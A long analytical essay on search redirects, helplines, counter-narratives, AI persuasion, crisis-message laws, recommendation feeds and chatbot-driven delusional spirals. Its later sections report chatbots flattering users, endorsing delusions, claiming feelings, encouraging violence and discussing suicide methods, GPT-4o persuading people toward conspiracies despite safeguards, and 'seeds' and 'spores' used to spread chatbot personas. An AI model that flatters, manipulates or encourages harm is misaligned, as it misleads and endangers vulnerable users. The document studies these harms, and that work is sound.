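Platforms can also respond to a risky search by adding a content advisory or a counter-message, such as a rival video or advert, to the results page. The search still works, so a former member or a researcher who triggers the message by accident loses only a few seconds. Companies have therefore used these tools freely. There is good evidence that some people click on them and some evidence that they bring people to a helpline, but very little evidence that they change the minds of people drawn to a violent group.

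### The Redirect Method

The best-known version began in 2015 as a way to compete with Islamic State for viewers. Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and the London company Moonshot called it the Redirect Method. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method* (2023) describes how staff list keywords that suggest an interest in the group, then buy adverts that appear when someone searches for them. The adverts lead to videos that staff have chosen because they answer the group's claims.

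For instance, someone who searches for news of life under Islamic State might click on an advert and find a video of residents describing food shortages. Moonshot prefers to use existing videos, including ones that weren't made as counter-propaganda. It also tries to keep the video close to the subject of the search, since people tend to leave when they don't get what they clicked on.

Other companies adapted the idea. YouTube built it into its search, so that certain keywords brought up a playlist of videos debunking recruiters' claims. Facebook used a notice instead of videos and was open about its purpose. According to Gizmodo Australia, 191 terms linked to neo-Nazism brought up a notice that the words might be associated with dangerous groups, with a link to an organisation that helps people leave them.

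Google's panel for suicidal searches works the same way, except that there is no opponent to counter. It puts a helpline at the top of the results, and FOX 5 DC's *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results* reports that Google later added ready-made messages that a person in distress could send to ask for help. All these tools depend on recognising the search, so they have the weaknesses of any list of words. They also work better in some languages than others. *English speakers more likely to receive automated suicide prevention advice* reports that whether Google shows the helpline depends partly on the language of the search.

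### Clicks, calls and conversations

According to The Intercept's *Google program to deradicalize jihadis will be used for right-wing American extremists* (2016), the Redirect Method's first eight-week pilot used 1,700 keywords and reached 320,000 people. They watched more than half a million minutes of video, an average of about a minute and a half each.

The research organisation RAND evaluated a later campaign in 2018. *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2019) reports that 3.2 per cent of people who saw an advert against jihadist material clicked on it, which matched the average for all advertising. The rate for adverts against far-right material was 2.2 per cent. Viewers then watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. These click rates are a reasonable start, but RAND noted that the real question was whether the videos changed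 anyone's views or actions, and it had no measure of that.

Moonshot still judges its campaigns mainly by how many people see, click and watch. A click may come from a sympathiser with doubts, a student, or a convinced supporter who wants something to laugh at. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaigning organisation, similarly criticises these measures and adds that counter-narrative videos are scarce. In April 2018 it searched YouTube for terms associated with Islamic extremism and reviewed 710 videos. Only 15 could count as counter-narratives.

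Campaigns that put users in touch with a person give a better measure, because someone can count the conversations. Three have published enough figures to compare. Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme*, an evaluation which Facebook paid for, gives figures for Facebook's pilot in the United States and Australia from November 2019 to March 2020. Moonshot's *Somewhere Trusted to Turn* covers March to December 2025 of a New Zealand programme that offered counselling to people looking at violent material. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues placed adverts for a hotline beside searches related to suicide and reported the results in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*.

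| Campaign | Times shown | Clicks | Contact with a helper | Times shown per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal searches, Google | 16,505 | 664 (4.0%) | 101 calls | 163 |
| Neo-Nazi searches, Facebook | 57,523 | 2,288 (4.0%) | 25 conversations | 2,301 |
| Violent material, New Zealand | 178,717 | 4,174 (2.3%) | 8 requests for help | 22,340 |

The click rates are close, but the hotline adverts produced contact more than a hundred times as often as the New Zealand offers did. Clicks are evidently a poor measure of the outcome the sponsors wanted. The difference makes sense, because many people who search for ways to die are already in distress and want it to stop, while someone watching gore may not think they have a problem. A few of the New Zealand searches came from people trying to leave a violent community. They saw the offer 46 times and responded five times, which is a far higher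 rate, though the numbers are tiny.

The New Zealand programme also advertised to people who were worried about somebody else. These people, often parents and grandparents, made 17 of its 25 requests for help. This may be the more useful finding for high-control groups, because members who have learned to distrust outsiders are unlikely to click on an offer of help, but their relatives might.

Little is known about what happens after the conversation, so an advert can send a person to a service that may or may not work. Facebook sent people to Life After Hate, an American organisation with an exit service. RTI's government-funded *FY2020 Targeted Violence Terrorism Prevention (TVTP) Grant Evaluation* examined how that service ran but did not measure what became of its clients. Lewis and Marsden (2025), in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, reviewed research on this kind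 of individual support and concluded that its effectiveness "remains poorly understood", though they found that trust and good relationships help staff deliver this support.

### Helplines

The evidence on suicide prevention is somewhat better. In a second study, Onie and colleagues showed adverts 120,881 times. People clicked on them 6,227 times, or about 5 per cent of the time, and 1,419 of those clicks led to further action on the website. Google was probably showing its own helpline banner to many of the same people, so the adverts seem to have reached some people the banner had not. Adverts that use the word "suicide" attract more engagement from people whose searches suggest high risk, and less from people whose searches are vaguer.

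The trial measured engagement, so it can't show whether anyone was safer a week later. Evidence on broader campaigns has a similar limitation. Gould (2024), in *Breaking the silence suicide prevention media campaign in Oregon*, compared Oregon with eight states that had similar suicide rates. In the 30 days after a week-long media campaign began in April 2019, the national helpline received 2,488 calls from Oregon numbers, compared with the 2,283 expected without the campaign. This 9 per cent rise was statistically significant, but it doesn't show whether the callers were helped.

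Offering a helpline number may also be less effective than asking why someone hasn't called it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this in 2019 on Koko, an online peer-support service. An automated system detected users in crisis and gave some of them a list of crisis services. Others also answered a question about what was putting them off, such as a fear that police would come, and received a short reply addressing it. This second group was 23 per cent more likely than the first to say later that they had used a service. In the Netherlands, 113 Suicide Prevention's *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* registers a trial with 775 participants that compares a similar exchange with plain advisory text. A chatbot could hold that exchange far more naturally than a search page.

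### Do counter-messages change beliefs?

Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, pooled 19 experiments that compared a counter-narrative with something else, 12 of them randomised. In the randomised studies, a counter-narrative reduced risk factors such as hostility to another group by 0.38 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the studies that tested the same people before and after, the reduction was 0.05, which chance could explain.

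Some of the results behind the average are odd. In one experiment, film and television clips of Muslims helping Americans made viewers less afraid for their safety but increased social stigma towards Muslims by 1.68 standard deviations, among the largest effects in the review. Very few studies measured anything close to violence, such as agreement that violence is a useful means, and those found no benefit. Most participants were university or school students. The review is therefore fair evidence that a story can briefly reduce prejudice among students, but it provides little evidence about recruits.

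Few campaigns outside the laboratory have been evaluated for their effect on attitudes to extremism, so they are less informative than they should be. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns, and rated 21 of the evaluations as low quality and one as high. Only three measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two of those found no significant difference, and in the third some attitudes improved and others got worse. Several evaluations reported that the audience probably opposed extremist violence before the campaign began. RAND's *Countering Violent Extremism in Indonesia*, which is typical of the more careful work, found partial success on some attitudes and negative effects on others.

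The largest randomised trial concerns ethnic hatred. For *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) identified 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had engaged with hateful posts, and assigned about half to receive short videos of Nigerian celebrities over 20 weeks. X delivered the adverts to fewer than half of the assigned users. Hateful posts fell by 2.5 per cent across the assigned group, or an estimated 5.5 per cent among people who received a video. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months.

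The study is well designed and measures behaviour, and an effect of that size could be worthwhile across a whole country. But users posted 4.6 per cent less overall, so the videos may have reduced the time people spent posting more than they reduced hatred. The more hateful half of the sample showed no significant change. However, Jahani and colleagues found that hateful accounts lost reposts when more of their audience had been assigned the videos, which resembles Facebook's experience of removing organisers. It may be easier to reduce a committed person's audience than to change that person.

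Platforms could run many more such trials. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes one with the right population and comparison. Facebook and its partners studied a small audience already engaging with Islamist terrorist content, and compared people who saw counter-messages with people who didn't.

### Former members, officials and the charge of persecution

Most practitioners think former members make the best messengers because they know what the group promises and no one can say they never believed in it. Speckhard, Ghazi and Ellenberg explain that their campaign, Breaking the ISIS Brand, used defectors, returnees and imprisoned members as speakers because audiences distrust outsiders. Treacy and colleagues found that viewers largely accepted such speakers as authentic, though some called them weak or stupid or said they showed too little remorse. Prisoners also have an incentive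 to say they regret joining, whether or not they do.

In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) tested whether the source of a counter-message matters. They randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read either a neutral text or one of nine messages against Islamic State, which combined three sources (a defector, an imam and the US government) with three arguments (social, political and religious). On average, the messages slightly reduced support for Islamic State. The defector's messages worked best and the government's worst, but the differences were small, and the argument mattered more than the source. Only two of the nine messages clearly reduced support compared with the neutral text. In the more effective one, a defector said that the group's leaders lie and take advantage of recruits' loneliness and insecurity. A verse from the Quran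 made no significant difference, whoever quoted it.

The study is better known for finding that five of the nine messages appeared to backfire among people with a strong need for certainty, whom the researchers considered most at risk of radicalisation. If this is right, the average effect can be badly misleading. Suppose a message lowers support by 0.3 points among 90 per cent of readers but raises it by 0.5 among the 10 per cent most at risk. Average support falls by 0.22 points, so the campaign looks like a success even though it has made the people most likely to join more supportive.

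The backfire result may not be reliable, however. The researchers measured the need for certainty with only two questions, one of which was whether people disliked unpredictable situations. Among those who read the neutral text, people with a strong need for certainty did not support Islamic State more than others did, so it is doubtful that they were the at-risk group. Average support for Islamic State was also 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is implausibly high for American Muslims, and it rose with education. Some members of the paid online panel may have been clicking at random. The result is a reason to test counter-narratives for backfire, but it is too weak to support the paper's advice that governments should stop using them.

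Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *How feasible is a counter-narrative in preventing radicalisation* describes an experiment in which a generic counter-narrative sometimes made matters worse, depending on how reflectively people think, while approaches that drew the audience into the reasoning did better. *Hostile counterspeech drives users from hate subreddits* found that polite replies did not stop newcomers from taking part in Reddit's hate forums, but a single hostile reply made them much less likely to continue. However, those newcomers may have taken their views to a more welcoming forum.

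Critics also object that a warning may advertise a group to people who had never heard of it, and that it may confirm the group's claim that the world is against it. Unwanted publicity is a serious problem for warnings on posters and television, but much less so for a notice that appears only after someone has searched for the group by name. Reddit's quarantine warnings did not seem to draw people to the forums they covered. Treacy and colleagues also note that counter-messages share keywords with the material they oppose, so a platform's recommendations may lead viewers from the counter-messages to that material.

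The objection about persecution is harder to answer. Say No to Terror, an Arabic campaign whose sponsors hid their identity, attracted accusations of anti-Islamic propaganda and many parody videos. Many high-control groups tell members that outsiders will attack them, and a leader could cite a notice from Google as proof of such attacks. The organisers of the Bible class in Victoria warned students that friends and family might be confused. Nobody seems to have measured how members of such groups respond to these notices. A sensible precaution would be to disclose who is behind the message and describe conduct the reader can check, such as a rule against telling friends about the class, without calling the group a cult.

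### Assistants that answer back

An assistant can ask what a person believes, while the makers of a video have to guess. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to change the person's mind. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

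Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, so someone who started at 80 on a scale of 100 would typically finish at about 64. The effect was just as large two months later. Around a quarter of the believers ended the conversation below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and judged 99 per cent of them true. These results are much stronger than those for videos. They surprised many psychologists, who had thought that evidence could do little to change beliefs that meet an emotional need.

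Later experiments help explain the result. *Just the facts* (2025), by the same three researchers, varied the model's instructions and found that the effect depended on factual counter-evidence, since a model that could not use facts persuaded hardly anyone. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and their belief fell about as much as it did among participants who knew it was an AI. For this purpose, the messenger may matter less than the people running the campaigns against Islamic State assumed, as long as the reply addresses the reader's own reasons. That would fit the work of Bélanger and colleagues, who found that the argument mattered more than the speaker and suggested one-to-one conversation as a safer way to deliver it.

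Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, even with OpenAI's standard safeguards in place, and people rated the version that promoted the conspiracy more favourably. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made its case for the conspiracy much weaker, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief. Current models have different safeguards, so the figures may not hold for them. But the experiment shows that persuasiveness by itself doesn't favour the truth, so training a chatbot to draw people away from extremist groups also makes it,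 to some extent, better at recruiting for them.

### Volunteers and members

People in these studies agreed to take part, were paid and read several long replies. They could give up a theory about the Kennedy assassination without losing anything. A committed member of a high-control group may have her home, her marriage and her children's friendships inside it, and somebody has probably told her not to read criticism. Only 2 to 4 per cent of the people the redirect campaigns reached clicked at all, which suggests how much the studies' results may depend on using people who had agreed to take part.

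The beliefs also differ. A model can examine the evidence for a claim that the moon landings were filmed in a studio, but loyalty to a teacher rests partly on experiences that facts can't refute, such as a warm welcome after a bereavement. It is encouraging that Costello, Pennycook and Rand found an effect even among people who called their conspiracy theory important to their identity. However, those people were alone at a screen, whereas a member of a group goes back to it afterwards.

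The findings probably apply best to people who have just received an invitation and to members who already have doubts. Both might ask an assistant about a group unprompted, and both want facts such as who runs the class, what it costs later and what former members say. Barker's workshop findings suggest that most people at this stage will leave anyway, so a trial would need a comparison group. Researchers could recruit people invited by an undisclosed organisation and randomly assign half of them to a conversation with an assistant that explains how to check such groups. Six months later, they could ask everyone how much money and time they had spent on the group and whether they had lost friends. No such trial seems to have been published.

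Some people are recruited without being persuaded of any ideology. Sivignon (2026) argues in *Escape The Void* that efforts to change ideology are badly suited to networks such as 764, where status, grooming and blackmail hold people together. A girl whose abusers are blackmailing her with pictures needs someone to help her report it and a service that understands trauma, not a better argument. An assistant that treats her only as radicalised, or only as suicidal, will miss these needs.

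### Tessa

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa shows how a tested intervention can become an untested one. Psychologists designed it to deliver a short prevention programme about body image, using replies they had written in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, it slightly reduced concern about weight and shape for six months.

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In spring 2023 the charity announced that it would close its human helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union, and public attention turned to the bot. In late May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published her conversation with it. Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. The charity took the bot down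 within days.

Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a generative question-and-answer feature to a system designed to follow a script. The charity said it had not approved the change. Much of the advice would have been unremarkable on a general dieting site, so a filter for shocking content might have let it through. It was dangerous because of who was asking and where. The good trial results came from the scripted version, and nobody had repeated the trial after the change.

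Models in 2026 are far better than the software behind Tessa at recognizing who is asking. But assistants now change every few months, and people judge each new version by the reputation of the last. An operator that wants to cite a trial should repeat at least its safety tests whenever it changes the model. The charity also had no helpline left to fall back on, because of a decision about staff and money that better software could not have corrected.

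### Crisis messages and the laws that require them

AI assistants' crisis messages began as copies of Google's panel. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. By their account, the crisis message worked as designed, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave him helpline numbers. But they said it also discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

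OpenAI added parental controls the next month, including alerts to parents if the system detects signs that a teenager may be in acute distress. In October 2025 it announced that it had retrained its main model with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of the new model's replies met the company's standard, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so any such standard is open to dispute.

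Anthropic published comparable figures in December 2025. Its Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 per cent of test conversations that ran over several turns. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 4.1, was 56 per cent on the longer conversations. Those models are now a year old, but the newer one was a clear improvement. The gap between single messages and whole conversations matters most here, because a panel on a search page doesn't have to handle a long conversation.

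Both companies measured whether the model's responses matched what experts wanted. That is a closer measure than clicks of whether an exchange helped the user, but it is still indirect. To find out, an operator would have to ask users some days later, with their consent, whether they had contacted anyone and how they were. Koko did this with a much simpler system.

Lawmakers have started to require crisis messages. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. The Californian law requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol to prevent the bot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a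 break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This is like counting how often an advert appeared. A high number could mean that the bot attracts people in distress, that it detects them well, or that it shows a helpline number to many users who don't need it. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. That requirement may prove more useful than the count if regulators enforce it.

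SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over a continuing relationship, but exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service. Whether it covers a general-purpose assistant may depend on how people use it. Neither state's law mentions coercive groups. A user who says her teacher has forbidden her to see her sister has not expressed suicidal thoughts, and no national helpline exists for her situation that a company could display, so the assistant has to find her something more specific, such as an organisation for former members or a domestic violence service.

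### Persuading someone out of a religion

Most people would be glad if an assistant talked somebody out of joining Islamic State, but less glad if it talked somebody out of becoming a nun. Both are demanding religious commitments that may alarm relatives, so an operator needs a way to tell them apart that does not depend on which religions its staff find reasonable.

Persuasion about religion is generally legitimate. Missionaries and atheists both do it, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids only coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion. The deprogrammers of the 1970s were wrong because they kidnapped people, whether or not the doctrines they attacked were false. An assistant can't lock anyone in a room, but it can talk to hundreds of millions of people, adapt its case to what each has confided, and never reveal that it has a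 goal. No missionary has had those powers, and a company could quietly use them against small religions.

Much of the difficulty goes away when the user has asked for the information. A user who asks whether her teacher's healing claims are true should get a straight answer with the evidence, and someone who asks for the best arguments against his own faith should get them. If a user only mentions his church while asking for help with a timetable, the assistant should not start a debate. The experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest keeping to checkable facts, since those produced the effect. An assistant can describe a group's finances, its court cases and what happens to people who leave, and still take no position on whether God spoke to the founder.

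The conduct test from Victoria also helps here. An assistant can ask a novice in a convent and a student of an online guru the same questions about disclosure, doubt and leaving, and let each of them work out the answers. A convent that explains its vows over several years and lets people leave would do well on these questions. An operator could check its model's fairness by giving it identical descriptions of conduct with the group names swapped, to see whether it warns people about an unfamiliar sect but reassures them about an established church.

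Relatives raise a different problem, because the person they want to persuade hasn't asked for help. A father who wants a message that will bring his daughter home has a good motive, but the parents who hired deprogrammers also believed they had one. The assistant can help him write something honest that keeps contact open. It should decline to write as a fictitious former member, even though former members are persuasive, because if his daughter found out, she would have good reason never to trust him again.

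An assistant is justified in giving a warning the user didn't ask for when her life is in danger. If a user says that her pastor has told her to stop taking insulin, the assistant should tell her plainly that this could kill her within days and urge her to get medical help, whatever she believes about prayer. A harder case is an adult Jehovah's Witness who asks for help writing an advance directive to refuse a blood transfusion, because her refusal is a settled religious decision that doctors in many countries must respect. The assistant can make sure that she knows the medical risks and the alternatives, and can ask whether she has been able to discuss the decision with her doctor without anyone from the congregation present. If she has, and still refuses, the assistant should help her write the directive.

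## Recommendation feeds and agreeable chatbots that lead people further in

Counter-messages compete with a platform's own recommendations, which can lead viewers back to the material the messages oppose. A chatbot's replies can also lead a person further into an idea. In some conversations that went on for weeks, chatbots agreed with users' false beliefs and helped elaborate them.

### How a feed responds to attention

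TikTok's "For You" feed, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels play one recommended video after another. Software predicts which video will hold a viewer's attention, largely from what has held it before. It can learn this from how long the viewer spends on each video, even if they never search for anything or press "like".

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) includes an account by Maëlle, an 18-year-old in France. She joined TikTok in early 2021 to swap funny videos with a friend, while she was struggling after being bullied at school. A new song kept appearing in her feed. She became interested in its lyrics about the singer's dark moments, and was soon seeing videos about depression and self-harm.

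The human rights organisation set up three TikTok accounts in July and August 2025, each registered to a 13-year-old in France. A researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. All three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video in the feeds was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did in under three hours.

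Few teenagers skip everything cheerful, so the first test was close to a worst case. Amnesty International therefore ran a second test with 12 automated accounts. Ten replayed part of the viewing history of an account from the first test, in five different lengths, and the other two watched only harmless videos. The researchers then collected 201 recommendations from each account without reacting to any. When sad videos made up 4.9 per cent of the history, they made up almost 13 per cent of the recommendations, and at 7.6 per cent of the history, they made up 16 per cent. Watching videos about self-harm also brought more of them, but the effect was smaller.

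Comparing the sad videos the accounts watched with those they were then shown exaggerates the effect somewhat, because TikTok evidently shows some sad videos to everyone. The steady rise in sad recommendations from one viewing history to the next is better evidence that watching such videos brings more of them. On the other hand, the automated accounts couldn't like, save or comment, so a real user would give the software more information. TikTok has told European regulators that it breaks up concentrations of sad content, but the researchers saw no sign of this in the feeds they ran by hand. The company did not comment on the findings.

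*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) looked at what children see when they express no interest in anything. The researchers created 20 accounts registered to users aged 13 or 18. They used 12 of them to scroll through 300 videos per account, spending about 20 seconds on each, without searching or liking. Annotators then judged which videos were harmful.

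| Service | Harmful videos, age 13 | Harmful videos, age 18 | Time to first one, age 13 | Time to first one, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 7.8% | 5.7% | 3 min 49 s | 8 min 10 s |
| YouTube | 15.0% | 8.2% | 3 min 6 s | 3 min 31 s |
| Instagram | 14.2% | 8.2% | 4 min 2 s | 4 min 12 s |

The younger accounts saw more harmful videos on all three services, the opposite of what the companies' rules are meant to achieve. But the researchers defined harm very broadly. Nearly all the videos fell into their lowest category, which included a comedian's jokes about political revolutions. The YouTube accounts for 13-year-olds also had the loosest parental settings available. Each percentage came from only two accounts, so one unusual feed could account for much of any difference between them. The study shows that people can quickly be exposed to such videos without looking for them, but it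 doesn't show that this exposure has any later effect.

### The viewer's own choices

The other eight accounts in the same study searched between bouts of scrolling, first for ordinary words such as "football" and then for riskier ones such as "fasting". For the 13-year-olds, the overall share of harmful videos on TikTok was the same with or without searching, while on YouTube it was lower with searching, at 8 per cent instead of 15. YouTube's share rose from 7 per cent in the first round to 10.5 per cent after the riskier searches, but chance could explain that difference of seven videos in 200. Eltaher and colleagues also cite earlier research on YouTube videos for toddlers, which found a 3.5 per cent chance of reaching something inappropriate within ten recommendations.

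Research on real viewers suggests that their own choices play a larger part. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded what more than a thousand Americans watched on YouTube in 2020 (Science Advances, 2023). Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who had already expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment. These people often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos, and rarely clicked on the ones they saw.

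This result is compatible with Amnesty's. A fake account shows what a feed offers someone with a particular interest, while browsing records show how many people have that interest and where they got it. In Maëlle's story, her state of mind made her stop at the song, and the feed then showed her far more like it than she had asked for. The subject may also matter, because racists who want racist videos will find them without help, while few unhappy 13-year-olds set out to find videos about suicide.

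The YouTube data were also collected after the company had changed its recommendations. In January 2019 it began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. By December it said Americans were spending 70 per cent less time on such videos when they reached them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. An outside study by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid in 2020 found a smaller lasting fall, of about 40 per cent, in recommendations of conspiracy videos. Similarly, Reddit's quarantines did more to keep newcomers out than to change existing members.

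Reducing recommendations therefore seems to protect people who are not yet involved. But all these figures measure exposure or participation, and nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people went on to join a high-control group.

### Agreement, memory and constant availability

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years to ask questions such as whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. According to Michigan Public, the conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. He now belongs to a support group for people whose use of chatbots has harmed them.

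While a feed could have offered Brooks other people's videos about pi, ChatGPT wrote a new reply to each of his messages. Three features of assistants can make such replies hard to resist.

The first is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace it partly to training. People rate a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. But people like to hear that they are right, so the ratings reward agreement as well as accuracy. A feed that relies on viewing time has a similar flaw, because what holds someone's attention may not be good for them.

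A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a user who reasons carefully. Suppose she gives her theory a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She asks a chatbot about it and reasonably assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to support a true theory as a false one. Each supportive reply then doubles the odds, so after five replies they are 32 to 4, and she is 89 per cent sure. But if the chatbot would have supported any theory she proposed, her assumption was wrong and the replies were not evidence, so she should still be at 20 per cent.

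The numbers are invented, but Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a formal model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They vary how sycophantic the chatbot is and show that sycophancy can cause an ideally rational user to become confident in an outlandish belief. A formal model can only establish that this is possible, but the result suggests that intelligence and good reasoning protect people less than they might hope. The chatbot doesn't have to invent facts, since it could mislead a user by mentioning only the true ones that favour her theory.

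The second feature is memory. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so if it and the user have treated an idea as true for an hour, it tends to keep doing so. In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past chats, so a user who starts a new chat the next day may no longer get a fresh opinion.

Third, an assistant is always available, whereas a friend who hears the same theory every night will eventually change the subject or go to bed. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Most of them presumably come to no harm. Two studies by OpenAI and MIT, which Dohnány and colleagues discuss, found that heavy users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, a result driven mainly by a small group of very isolated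 people. Those people may have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely.

### The conversations of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such conversations contain. The team, based mainly at Stanford, obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. Some people answered an advertised survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation that has documented almost 300 cases. The researchers left out any log that showed no sign of delusion, so their figures cannot show how often conversations go badly. About 81 per cent of the chats whose model they could identify used GPT-4o, and 12 per cent used GPT-5.

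The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot endorses a delusion", and had a language model apply them to every message. To check the results, human raters judged 20 messages for each code.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Model's labels that most human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
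| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 8% | 7 of 11 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 3% | No labels in the sample |

The figure for claimed feelings is fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance may be far too high, because human raters accepted fewer than a third of the labels they checked, though they also often disagreed with one another. Even at a third of the reported rate, a user who exchanged hundreds of messages a week would be told many times that they were important.

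Several users began with something ordinary. One asked for career advice and was later planning a wedding to a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character from it. About half developed scientific theories, such as one about how to travel faster than light. One tried to found a church. One came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, talked of killing its employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

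Safeguards were unreliable in these conversations. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of the cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them in about 17 per cent of cases and encouraged them in 33 per cent, according to the paper's chart. The 33 per cent figure is doubtful, because human raters agreed with only three of the ten labels they checked for encouraging violence.

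Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. Conversations also ran longer after claims of consciousness. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may prompt them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and to claim or imply that it had feelings.

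### What psychiatrists have seen

Alastair Reid and his colleague Matthew Nour, an Oxford psychiatrist and the senior author of the paper by Dohnány and colleagues, have seen similar cases in British clinics, among patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The paper doesn't give the number of patients, and it acknowledges that such reports cannot establish what caused the illness. For example, someone may talk to a chatbot all night because they are already becoming manic.

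The paper explains this as a feedback loop. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user returns with more confidence and more detail, which shape the next reply. The paper compares this to folie à deux, a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people may also be at particular risk because they have fewer friends to contradict them.

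The researchers tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoid. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This supports the half of the theory about how a model responds to a suspicious user. It is weak evidence of how a person responds to the model, because no people took part. The paper discloses that Nour also works for Microsoft AI and that two of his co-authors work for Google DeepMind.

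A recruiter arrives with a doctrine, but in most of the Stanford cases the user supplied the first idea and the chatbot helped develop it. In the spring of 2025, however, many of them ended up with much the same belief, although this process alone would have left each user with a private one.

### Spiralism

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by the software engineer Adele Lopez (September 2025), described hundreds of Reddit accounts that had changed in the same way. A typical user reported having "awakened" a conscious being in ChatGPT. Posts about the user's old interests gave way to long mystical texts about spirals, recursion and consciousness, mostly written by the chatbot. Lopez called this quasi-religious outlook Spiralism.

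Its followers gathered on Reddit and Discord, where many started new groups. They shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that preserve a particular character so it can be revived. Many campaigned for AI rights. Some posted texts hoping developers would train future models on them.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April. She suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused the increase. Users credited ChatGPT's new memory feature, but OpenAI announced it on 10 April, after the increase had begun. The phenomenon subsided in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, though it brought GPT-4o back within days after users protested.

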